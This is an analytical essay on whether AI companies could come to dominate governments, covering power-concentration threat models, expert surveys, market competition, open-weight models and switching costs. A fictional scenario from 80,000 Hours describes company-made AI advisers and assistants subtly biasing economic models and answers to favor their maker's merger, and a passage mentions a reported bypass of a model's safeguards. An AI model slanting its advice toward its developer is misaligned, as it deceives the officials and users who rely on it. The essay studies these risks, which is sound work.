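A government that relies on a foreign AI company also relies on the government that regulates that company. For most countries, this may be a more immediate problem than the company itself overpowering the state. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access to Mythos, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept theirs.

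### Influence without a coup

Cotra's argument depends on one company being far ahead. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes ways of losing control that may not require such a lead. She sets out three routes by which a small group could come to make all the important decisions, and thinks they are most dangerous in combination.

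A group with vastly better AI might overpower a state by seizing its institutions, for example through a military coup of the kind Forethought describes. It might also hack the armed forces' systems, or persuade and outmaneuver everyone else without using force.

Another route is economic. Governments depend on citizens for work and taxes, which gives officials a selfish reason to keep them healthy and content. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, officials might cater to the companies instead. This would be an extreme form of what Lindblom called the privileged position of business. At the furthest extreme, one company or country would become richer than the rest of the world combined. 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate, roughly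 a tenth of 1%, so they are very far from that scale.

Hadshar's remaining route is interference with public understanding. People cannot resist a concentration of power they fail to notice, and secrecy or speed could keep them from noticing. AI advisers could also do this by favoring the companies behind them, whether because someone trained them to or because nobody checked for bias. Hadshar calls this the least studied route and doubts it would be enough by itself. Experiments are needed to test how far AI can shift people's opinions.

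Her invented scenario shows how the routes might combine. In 2029, a company called Apex AI builds AI that does research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

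By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, Paradox AI, that would give the combined company 60% of the computing power for US AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Those models run on Apex's technology and subtly favor Apex, but weaker AI systems can't detect the bias. When citizens ask their own AI assistants, which usually run on Apex or Paradox models, the answer is that the merger serves the national interest. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

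The scenario is fiction, and 80,000 Hours presents it as one possibility among many. Its most useful detail is that the dependence starts when the government merges the industry and then relies on a single supplier, Apex, for advice on how to regulate Apex. The company therefore doesn't need an unbeatable technical lead. This route to power is more plausible than a coup, since governments often take advice from the industries they regulate. It is also easier to prevent, because independent economic models might have saved the president's proposal.

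### What 272 experts thought

Surveys can show whether other specialists share these worries. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds covering 24 risks.

The experts gave "power centralization" an average severity of 3.47 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), compared with 3.49 for the highest-rated risks. On average, they estimated an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that it would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and an 11% chance if everyone took practical, cost-effective precautions. When asked to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization,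 making it the second most common choice after weapons and cyberattacks.

These numbers summarize experts' opinions, not how often anything happens, and the experts were judging something much broader than Cotra's argument. The definition of power centralization included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality. Catastrophic harm could mean a worldwide collapse of democracy or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe without expecting any company to overpower a state.

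The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts volunteered, and experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though they set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths instead of one million. The survey is a reason to take power concentration seriously, but the 18% figure is not an estimate of the probability that Cotra is right.

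### From concentration to catastrophe

Even a very powerful company would not necessarily end self-government. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself show that people have permanently lost control, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or reform the institutions that use it. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why each of these would fail, and evidence for one step toward that outcome does not establish the next.

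An outcome that depends on a long chain of steps is also less likely than the individual steps. If each of the five claims in Cotra's argument has a 60% chance of coming true (another invented number), assuming the earlier ones have, the whole chain has a chance of about 8%. That would still be an alarming chance of losing control of a country, so the objection is a better reason to doubt confident predictions than to reject precautions.

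80,000 Hours gives two reasons why the damage might be permanent. Workers cannot win anything by striking if nobody needs their labor, and an AI-run government could preserve a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. But both reasons assume that the economy and the military already run almost entirely on AI. They explain why recovery would be difficult by then, but are much less persuasive about the years before, when voters, courts and officials could still act.

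The organization also accepts that power might stay distributed. AI may improve too slowly for anyone to gain a decisive lead, and people who already hold power have strong reasons to resist a newcomer. People plotting to seize power would also hesitate to use an AI they suspected might turn on them.

The state could also take control of AI companies before one of them overpowers it. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalize these companies. After the events of June 2026, this seems at least as plausible as a company overpowering the US government. But it would not remove the danger, because stronger government oversight can also make it easier for an official to seize power, as 80,000 Hours notes, even while making it harder for a company to do so.

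### Cotra's remedies and their costs

One of two rules that interest Cotra would require a company to sell to anyone any model that it uses internally. Competitors could then use the company's best AI to speed up their own research. In the invented tenfold case, if A had to sell its new model after one month and B immediately became ten times faster, the gap would settle at 12 ordinary months instead of 30.

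Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to sell its Mythos Preview model to everyone in April, including attackers, or stop using it. 80,000 Hours suggests a more flexible version, in which developers share their best AI widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties such as Congress and auditors. Someone would then have to decide what is safe, which Anthropic and the White House disagreed about. Neither version removes reliance on the leading company, because everyone would still be buying from it.

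The other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. A police force that depended on a company's AI would then not have to rely on the company's goodwill.

An AI system's duty to obey the law is hard to specify. Forethought asks what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal, or when an order's legality is unclear. A system could not refuse too often and still be useful to an army, but it would offer no protection against a coup if it always deferred to its commander. A rule against the clearest abuses, such as helping someone seize power, would probably be easier to write than a general duty to obey the law.

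Both of Cotra's rules need an outside party to check compliance. Some outside checking is already possible. According to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. The government still ordered the shutdown within days, apparently over a reported way around those safeguards. Checking would become much harder if one company moved far ahead of its inspectors, so governments would have to build expertise before they needed it.

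Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. This works only while the suppliers' AIs are close enough in capability to be a useful check on one another. Cotra considers trying to keep the suppliers level, but she thinks this would be hard to arrange precisely, and that a tighter race leaves companies less time for the safety work that keeps AI itself under human control.

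## The argument that competition and law keep AI companies in check

The leading AI developers are currently close in capability, and people who expect AI companies to stay under control often start from this fact. Buying AI from several suppliers protects a government only while the suppliers remain close. Together, these people make four separate claims, but few of them would defend all four.

One argument is that competitors stop any single company from becoming indispensable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues this in favor of open-weight models, and compares today's AI market to the time when one company tried to "own the front door to the web". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, expects states to remain more powerful than technology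 companies. Some people who worry about AI catastrophes see advantages in having only a few large developers, which is nearly the opposite of Mozilla's view.

### How close the leading developers are

Models from three developers score within about five points of one another on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 on November 17, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

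The ranking changes quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index on October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model was eight points behind the leader. Three weeks later, Google was two points behind OpenAI. Even in October, no model was best on all nine tests. Six models from five developers each led at least one, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

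Different models lead on other tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on a broad index kept by the research group Epoch AI, but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 26, 2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2 on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but called GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering.

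A government that lost access to the best model could therefore replace it with one that is nearly as capable, leaving aside the cost of switching. But these scores only cover models on public sale. The gap could be larger between the models that developers keep for themselves, which matter most in Cotra's argument.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A competing supplier can also raise its prices or cut a customer off. Open-weight models offer better protection if they are good enough, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

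Researchers usually measure open-weight models' lag behind closed models in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar measurements going back to 2025, including Barry's measurement for computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

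| Date | Comparison | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 3, 2026 | General capability, best Chinese model | 93 days | Raschka |
| December 3, 2026 | General capability, best US model | 177 days | Raschka |

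Open models have stayed around three or four months behind closed ones in general capability for over a year. Someone cut off by every closed developer could fall back on an open model about as good as the best one on sale in early autumn. For most office work, that would be only a nuisance. Computer security is different, because a defender who is six months behind may face attackers with newer models.

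The measured lag also depends on the test. In September, Mozilla reported that open models had "caught up", with the best of them three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. The following month, Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests, most of them with questions or answers that it keeps private, and the gap grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had announced but not yet released for download. The best models that people could download scored 32, against 58 for the leader. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that questions from public tests end up in training data, which raises the scores of models that do less well on unfamiliar work.

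A fixed lag between open and closed models may also matter more than it appears to. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If AI research accelerates as Cotra expects, the same three-month lag will mean a much larger difference in capability, and a fallback that is adequate now could become useless.

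This protection also relies on companies continuing to give their models away. The best open-weight model comes from China, and an American agency that refused to run it would have to use Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months further behind. A government could also ban open-weight models, which would be the kind of selective favor that Zingales's loop requires. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. This supports the view that closed developers have limited influence, although the government may have had other reasons.

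### Market shares and shared suppliers

Market shares have changed a lot. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%. Over the same period, Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. EconoTimes more recently gave Anthropic's share as 55%, though the two estimates may not count exactly the same spending.

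OpenAI had the best-known product in the industry and still lost its lead with business customers within two years, which suggests that an early leader isn't safe. But the rise in Anthropic's share from 12% to 40% to 55% is also what the early years of a monopoly would look like. These figures alone aren't enough to tell whether one is forming. One would have to see whether Anthropic's customers leave when its product is no longer the best.

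Competition between AI developers protects customers less if the developers depend on the same suppliers. They all rely on the same few companies in the chip supply chain, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from a few cloud companies, some of which also compete with them. Google sells Gemini but owns part of Anthropic, so it gains something when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, and may compete a little less fiercely as a result. If one of these suppliers failed or favored one developer, a customer with contracts with three developers might find that all three depended on that supplier.

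Open-weight models only partly avoid this problem, because the best ones need data-center chips. Smaller ones can run on a consumer graphics card, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models matched frontier performance within a year. People who don't want to depend on anyone can therefore run their own model, though it will be about a year behind the frontier.

### What falling prices show

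Falling prices are the best evidence that buyers benefit from competition. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of AI is falling four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did, and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

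A company that still charged last year's price for last year's capability would soon lose its customers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But buyers move to newer models, and the price of a completed task stopped falling. Newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and the amount of text they generate grew faster than the price of each word fell.

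Roodman's 13-fold fall in prices and Zhu's halving are compatible because Roodman tracks the price of the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. Zhu's figure is also sensitive to the choice of tests, since leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes it by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds of its size.

The best model has become more expensive to use. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task when Artificial Analysis tested it in October, and its successor, Fable 5.2, costs $26.54. Kan and colleagues write that many tasks already can't justify the expense. Meanwhile, OpenAI has cut the price of its top model by 20%, to the same list price as Fable 5.2, and sells a smaller model that matches the previous top model at about 15% of the cost per task. Buyers who can accept the best model of three months ago can therefore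 save a lot of money, but that doesn't help those who need the latest, such as an agency defending a power grid against hackers.

Falling prices are weaker evidence about market power than they seem, because a monopolist whose costs fell 13-fold would also cut its prices, though by less than a competitive company would. To tell a monopolist from a competitive company, we would need to know the developers' profit on each sale, which posted prices don't show. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' own prices are falling at every level of capability. If he is right, falling prices help the leading companies keep their customers.

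### The claim that AI spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor are less concerned with which company leads. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and diffusion, the process by which people and organizations change how they work. Different factors limit the speed of each, and they think diffusion is usually the slowest.

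Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. They expect AI to meet similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital has to find out whether a tool works on its own patients, settle who is liable when it fails, and satisfy a regulator, and a better model does not speed up any of these steps much.

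If those who make this argument are right, much of the case that an AI company could overpower a state fails. A research breakthrough would give a company better AI, but it wouldn't give the company control over anything. Armed forces would take years to come to rely on one company's AI, and in that time legislators could require a second supplier and other developers could catch up.

The two later clarified their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), writing that people confuse how fast a company can release a feature to users with how fast users change what they do. There was good evidence for this at the time. A month earlier, Sam Altman had said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using its more capable reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI introduced the first one.

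In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in *Asterisk* with three of the people behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company. So Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that Cotra's scenario would be dangerous, but they think it is unlikely to begin soon.

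Adoption in 2026 has been faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. A billion people trying a free assistant is not deep adoption, but spending by Anthropic's typical customer has risen ninefold, and companies do not usually increase their spending that much on a tool they barely use.

Much of the best evidence of fast adoption comes from software, where adoption is easy because programmers can test AI-written code within minutes and undo it if it fails. A court or a regiment can't test and undo AI's work this way. The 2026 figures are therefore a reason to doubt that adoption is slow everywhere, but they are little guide to adoption in the institutions whose dependence on AI would be most dangerous.

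Slow diffusion also does little to protect public opinion from AI companies. A company that wanted to influence an election would need a large audience that occasionally asks its assistant about politics, but it wouldn't need to change how anyone works. Several companies already have such an audience. Assistants built into search engines and office programs also reach users by default, so cautious institutions have no adoption decision to delay. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree. They list concentration of power among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology, because they think more dramatic catastrophes are then less likely.

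### What a state can do to a company

In 2021, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* that the largest technology companies had begun to rival states. Stephen Walt replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* that states would remain dominant. A company's property, staff and contracts are all within some country's borders, and that country can tax the company, sue it, withhold a license or send the police.

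The online retailer Alibaba had hundreds of millions of customers, but they did not protect it from the Chinese government. Its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech, and within two weeks, in November 2020, the authorities halted what would have been the world's largest share sale, by Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group. Five months later, they fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan ($2.8 billion).

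The closest American equivalent is the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Anthropic received the order in a letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, with no details of the security concern behind it. The order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models. The company believed the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards exposed only a few minor flaws that were already public.

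The government then used the order to obtain promises. Before officials withdrew the license requirement, Anthropic promised to search for and deal with security risks, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government when it saw malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Officials got these commitments in under three weeks, without a new law or a court case. No AI company has shown comparable power over a government. (The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a harder test, because the government wanted the company's help and not just its obedience.)

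Courts are much slower. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025, the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI assistants had begun to compete with search, but he barred the company from exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app. The case took five years to produce a restriction on AI products. The leading AI model changes every few weeks, so a remedy that takes this long may come after the market it was meant to fix has disappeared.

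Licensing and export controls are fast because officials need to persuade few people, but this also makes them a poor substitute for law. An official who can shut down a product by letter, without giving reasons, can use the same power to punish a company for its politics or to favor its competitor. The June order is strong evidence that the US government can control an AI company, but much weaker evidence that the public controls the government or the company.

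These powers keep companies in check only if the government wants to use them, and a president has reasons not to, given what Lindblom called the privileged position of business. 80,000 Hours expects voters, journalists and officials to resist a newcomer, but only if they can tell what is going on. Officials who rely on a company to understand its models may not be able to tell.

Most governments also have far less leverage over AI companies than the US or Chinese government does. Brazil or Italy can fine an American developer or block its service, but neither can order it to keep a service running. Blocking a useful service also hurts their own citizens first.

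### The case for a few large developers

The remaining claim is that some concentration is good, in its simplest version because it spreads costs over more users. If training a model costs $1 billion (an invented figure), that is $1 per user with a billion users and $100 per user with ten million. A large developer can therefore offer a free version that a small one could not afford. This is a real benefit, particularly for people in poor countries, but it lasts only as long as the company has a reason to keep the price low, so the argument still depends on some competition.

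Another version concerns national strength. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must stay ahead of China, and that a comfortable lead would give it time to make powerful AI safe. On this view, splitting chips and engineers among many small American companies would waste them. However, today's leading American developers got there while competing with one another, and Google's rapid recovery in November suggests that competition speeds them up. A country with three leading developers is also less vulnerable if one fails.

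The most serious argument for concentration is about safety, and 80,000 Hours presents it even though it wants to prevent extreme concentration. A developer with no competitors would be under no pressure to skimp on precautions. Fewer groups would have access to models that could help someone build a biological weapon. A regulator with a small expert staff could watch three companies more closely than thirty.

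Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the point about precautions mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins the race, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. If the leading team's capability is 0.3 above that of a competitor that takes no precautions, the leader can be sure of winning only by keeping *s* below 0.3, which leaves more than a 70% chance of disaster. If it were more than 1 ahead, it could take every precaution and still win. Adding teams usually shrinks the leader's margin, which can make a disaster more likely, especially where taking risks matters more than skill.

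This model counts only accidents as disasters. A team that wins safely and then uses its AI to take over a country counts as a success, so the model can't be used to weigh the danger of accidents against the danger of concentrated power. It also takes the number of teams as given. In reality, companies would have to compete to be among the survivors, and 80,000 Hours points out that this could raise the stakes and make them more reckless.

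The argument about misuse has better evidence. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download an open-weight model and no one can recall it, so these models are a good protection against a domineering supplier but are also impossible to police.

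Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from such dangers, arguing that confining AI to a few trusted developers would create single points of failure and that society should use AI widely to strengthen its defenses. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentration would reduce other AI risks on balance. It favors measures that help with both problems, such as audits that check whether anyone has tampered with a model's aims, which do not require more or fewer developers.

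Defenders of the industry sometimes argue both that rivalry protects customers from domination and that the largest companies have time to be careful, but each argument weakens the other. Customers are safe from domination if dozens of developers are close behind the leader, but that is also when the race is most intense. Two or three companies that are far ahead may have time to be careful, but the public has to trust them to use it.

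## Can people and businesses leave the AI products they rely on?

A competitor close behind the leader protects customers only if they can move to it. Moving has a switching cost, which includes the money and time spent, the data lost and the retraining needed. Customers stay with the leader as long as the competitor's advantage is worth less to them than that cost. The table shows this calculation for a person and a firm.

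| Invented example | A person | A firm with 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the competitor's advantage | $3 a month | $15 per employee a month |
| How far ahead the customer looks | One year | Two years |
| Total value of the advantage | $36 | $360,000 |
| Switching cost | $60 (three hours of setting up, at $20 an hour) | $400,000 ($150,000 for retraining, $200,000 for rebuilding software connections, $50,000 for security checks) |
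| Decision | Stay | Stay |

The person's supplier has some market power even though a better product exists. The supplier could raise its price by almost $2 a month and still keep her as a customer, because the competitor's advantage would be less than $60 over the year.

The firm's decision depends on how long its managers expect the competitor's lead to last. A three-year lead would be worth $540,000, enough to justify moving. But the leading AI model changes every few weeks, so managers can hardly count on a lead that long. If they expect it to last six months, it is worth only $90,000. Fast competition between developers gives customers good alternatives, but it also reduces the benefit of moving to any one of them.

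*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition in a model of how people choose search engines. Suppose a competitor is better by an amount *u* in every period, and the user cares *δ* times as much about each period as about the one before, with *δ* below 1. The total benefit is then worth *u*/(1 − *δ*), and the user switches if this exceeds the switching cost. In the model, people may also stay with a worse product even when the switching cost is low, because they never think about switching or because they underestimate a competitor they have never used.

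### What makes leaving expensive

Making an AI product the default mostly makes people less likely to consider leaving it, and makes leaving only slightly harder. Bundling is more of an obstacle. If a firm's office software includes an assistant, the firm saves nothing by dropping the assistant alone, so a competing assistant has to be worth its full price on top of what the firm already pays.

Employees may not get to choose which AI products they use. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Of those with a paid Copilot plan, 28% paid for it themselves, and the rest got it from an employer or school.

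Assistants also store things that users would miss, such as past conversations, files and preferences. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving becomes psychologically difficult once an assistant holds years of what someone has told it in confidence. The argument is theoretical, but it could apply to many people, since about a third of Zou's respondents used an assistant for companionship.

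An assistant that acts on a user's behalf is harder still to replace. The user has to let a new one into their email, calendar and files, and then find out what mistakes it makes there. A firm has to do this for every system its assistant connects to. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that a firm may have adapted its data, security processes and staff skills to one supplier's products. (Government agencies face these costs too.)

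AI could also make leaving cheaper. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), customers stay largely because moving records, reconfiguring settings and testing connections is tedious, but AI agents can increasingly do this work. If agents cut the invented firm's cost of rebuilding connections from $200,000 to $20,000, its total switching cost would fall to $220,000 and it would leave. However, the old supplier would have to let the agents access the data, and employees would still have to learn the new product.

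*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes the work of switching products from the harder problem of people staying on some networks because everyone else is there. Assistants have much less of this problem than social media. ChatGPT works just as well for someone whose friends all use Claude. The paper cites earlier researchers who expected competition between AI models to differ from other digital markets for this reason, and because switching costs were low.

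### What happened when researchers paid people to stop using Google

The best evidence on why people stay with a dominant product comes from web search. In spring 2024, Allcott and colleagues recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop. Before the experiment, 96% of them used Google for most of their searches. A browser extension recorded which search engine they used for the next two months, and 1,461 people completed the study.

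The researchers randomly divided the Google users into groups. A control group got no offer, and its use of search engines did not change. The main offers to the other groups were as follows.

| Offer to Google users | Share who moved to Bing | What they did later |
|---|---|---|
| A choice of default search engine, with help in changing it | 1.2% | Not applicable |
| $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder afterwards | 81% | 46% of them were still using Bing after two months |
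| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, followed by a free choice | 58% | 33% of them chose to keep Bing |

Only 1.2% of Google users left when a researcher walked them through switching, so effort was not the main thing keeping people on Google. Most users preferred Google, or at least thought they did. Some preferred it strongly. Among the people offered $25 to use Bing for two weeks, Bing's share rose only to 74%. But an offer of $1 brought Bing's share to 31%, so many people barely cared which one they used.

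The people who kept Bing after trying it for two weeks had the same free choice as the first group and differed only in having used Bing. When asked why they had stayed, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. So part of Google's share comes from people who have never given Bing a fair try, although the experiment cannot completely separate learning that Bing is good from forming a new habit.

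Inattention kept some participants on Bing after they were paid $10 to use it for two days and then heard nothing more. Of those still using Bing two months later, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. Using data from all the groups, Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs in search are negligible but that 34% of users never consider changing.

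The experiment supports Google's long-standing claim that competition is "only a click away", but only in the sense that switching takes little effort. That does little to help people who never think of switching or who wrongly believe that the other product is bad.

Many users also hardly reacted to worse search results. For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on every page. They noticed that the results were less relevant, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. A company whose users respond this weakly has considerable freedom to change what it shows them.

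In the researchers' simulation, Google stays far ahead even if everyone pays attention, knows how good Bing is and can switch without effort. Bing's share rises from 11% to 24%. Three of the five researchers once worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing, and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation.

### Do people stay with AI assistants for the same reasons?

People seem to think better of an assistant after using it, as they did with Bing. In Zou's survey, 76% of people who used Claude put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but did not use it. Some of that difference must come from people choosing an assistant they already trusted.

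But people try new assistants far more readily than new search engines. In the search experiment, only 6.6% of participants did more than a tenth of their searches with a search engine other than their default. Zou found that four in five assistant users had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. So ChatGPT probably benefits less than Google Search does from users not knowing the alternatives.

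Users also seem to use a different assistant when the benefit is large. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of Zou's respondents and Claude for 7%. For coding, though, 33% mainly used Claude and 39% ChatGPT.

Defaults seem to matter less for AI assistants than one might expect from the search experiment. Meta AI is built into some of the world's most popular apps, and 20.5% of respondents had used it in the past month, but only 0.6% relied on it for most of their tasks. For Copilot, another built-in assistant, the figures were 35% and 4%. Building an assistant into products people already use gets them to try it but doesn't make them depend on it. Gemini's figures were much higher, at 77% and 25%, but its placement on phones and in search may not be the only reason, since Google's models are also among the best.

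Gemini's users most resemble the people who stayed with Google Search. They reported the lowest switching costs of any group, but only 38% of them used a second assistant for some tasks, compared with 51% of Claude's users. Most could apparently leave without much trouble but haven't seen a reason to.

Leaving an assistant is probably harder than leaving a search engine, because a search engine stores little that its users would miss. The search experiment also excluded phones, where changing a built-in product can be harder. Both studies recruited people through Prolific, an online survey panel whose members are probably more comfortable with new software than most people.

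Zou's survey also allows a rough estimate of how much worse an assistant could get before people left. Respondents' choices between imaginary subscription plans implied that they would pay $6.46 a month, or about $78 a year, to avoid sponsored answers. If an assistant introduced sponsored answers, a typical user would therefore leave for an equally good competitor without them, at the same price, unless switching cost more than $78. People often put up with advertising that they say they would pay to avoid, so a lower switching cost may be enough to keep them.

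Firms that build their own software can make it easy to switch AI suppliers later. Routing services such as OpenRouter provide a single connection to many developers' models, so a firm can send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The firm can then change supplier by changing a setting and repeating some tests. But routing helps much less when a firm's employees keep their files and past conversations in one company's assistant and have built their working habits around it.

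Using a second supplier is also different from leaving the first. OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% to 27% in two years. That could have happened without any customers leaving if the market had grown by 85% and all the new spending had gone to competitors. The figures show that new business was open to competition, but not how many firms with years of work built around one assistant have moved it to another.

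### Google's payments and Apple's choice of Gemini

Companies that control phones, browsers and messaging apps can affect which assistants people try. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists control of distribution as one of four chokepoints that large technology companies could use against new AI developers.

In the United States, the main legal dispute is over what Google may pay for. The 2025 ban on exclusive deals lets a phone maker that installs Gemini also install ChatGPT. But Google can still pay to be the default search engine, and it was spending $26 billion a year to do so. In July 2026, antitrust enforcers asked an appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

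The states that joined the search case against Google want to ban it from paying for default positions on phones. They argue that otherwise Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google is also appealing, and both sides asked the court to hear the appeals as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

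Critics already consider the remedies a failure. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) points out that a second judge has found that Google broke the law, this time over advertising technology, and has also declined to break up the company. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

The search experiment suggests that a ban on payments would do little by itself. Apple might choose Google without being paid, and most users would be content. A ban would matter much more if it led phone makers to install a different search engine, because many people would then try it and some would keep it. In the researchers' simulation, making Bing the default in every browser raises its share by 39 percentage points. It also leaves users worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many are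 stuck with a search engine they like much less.

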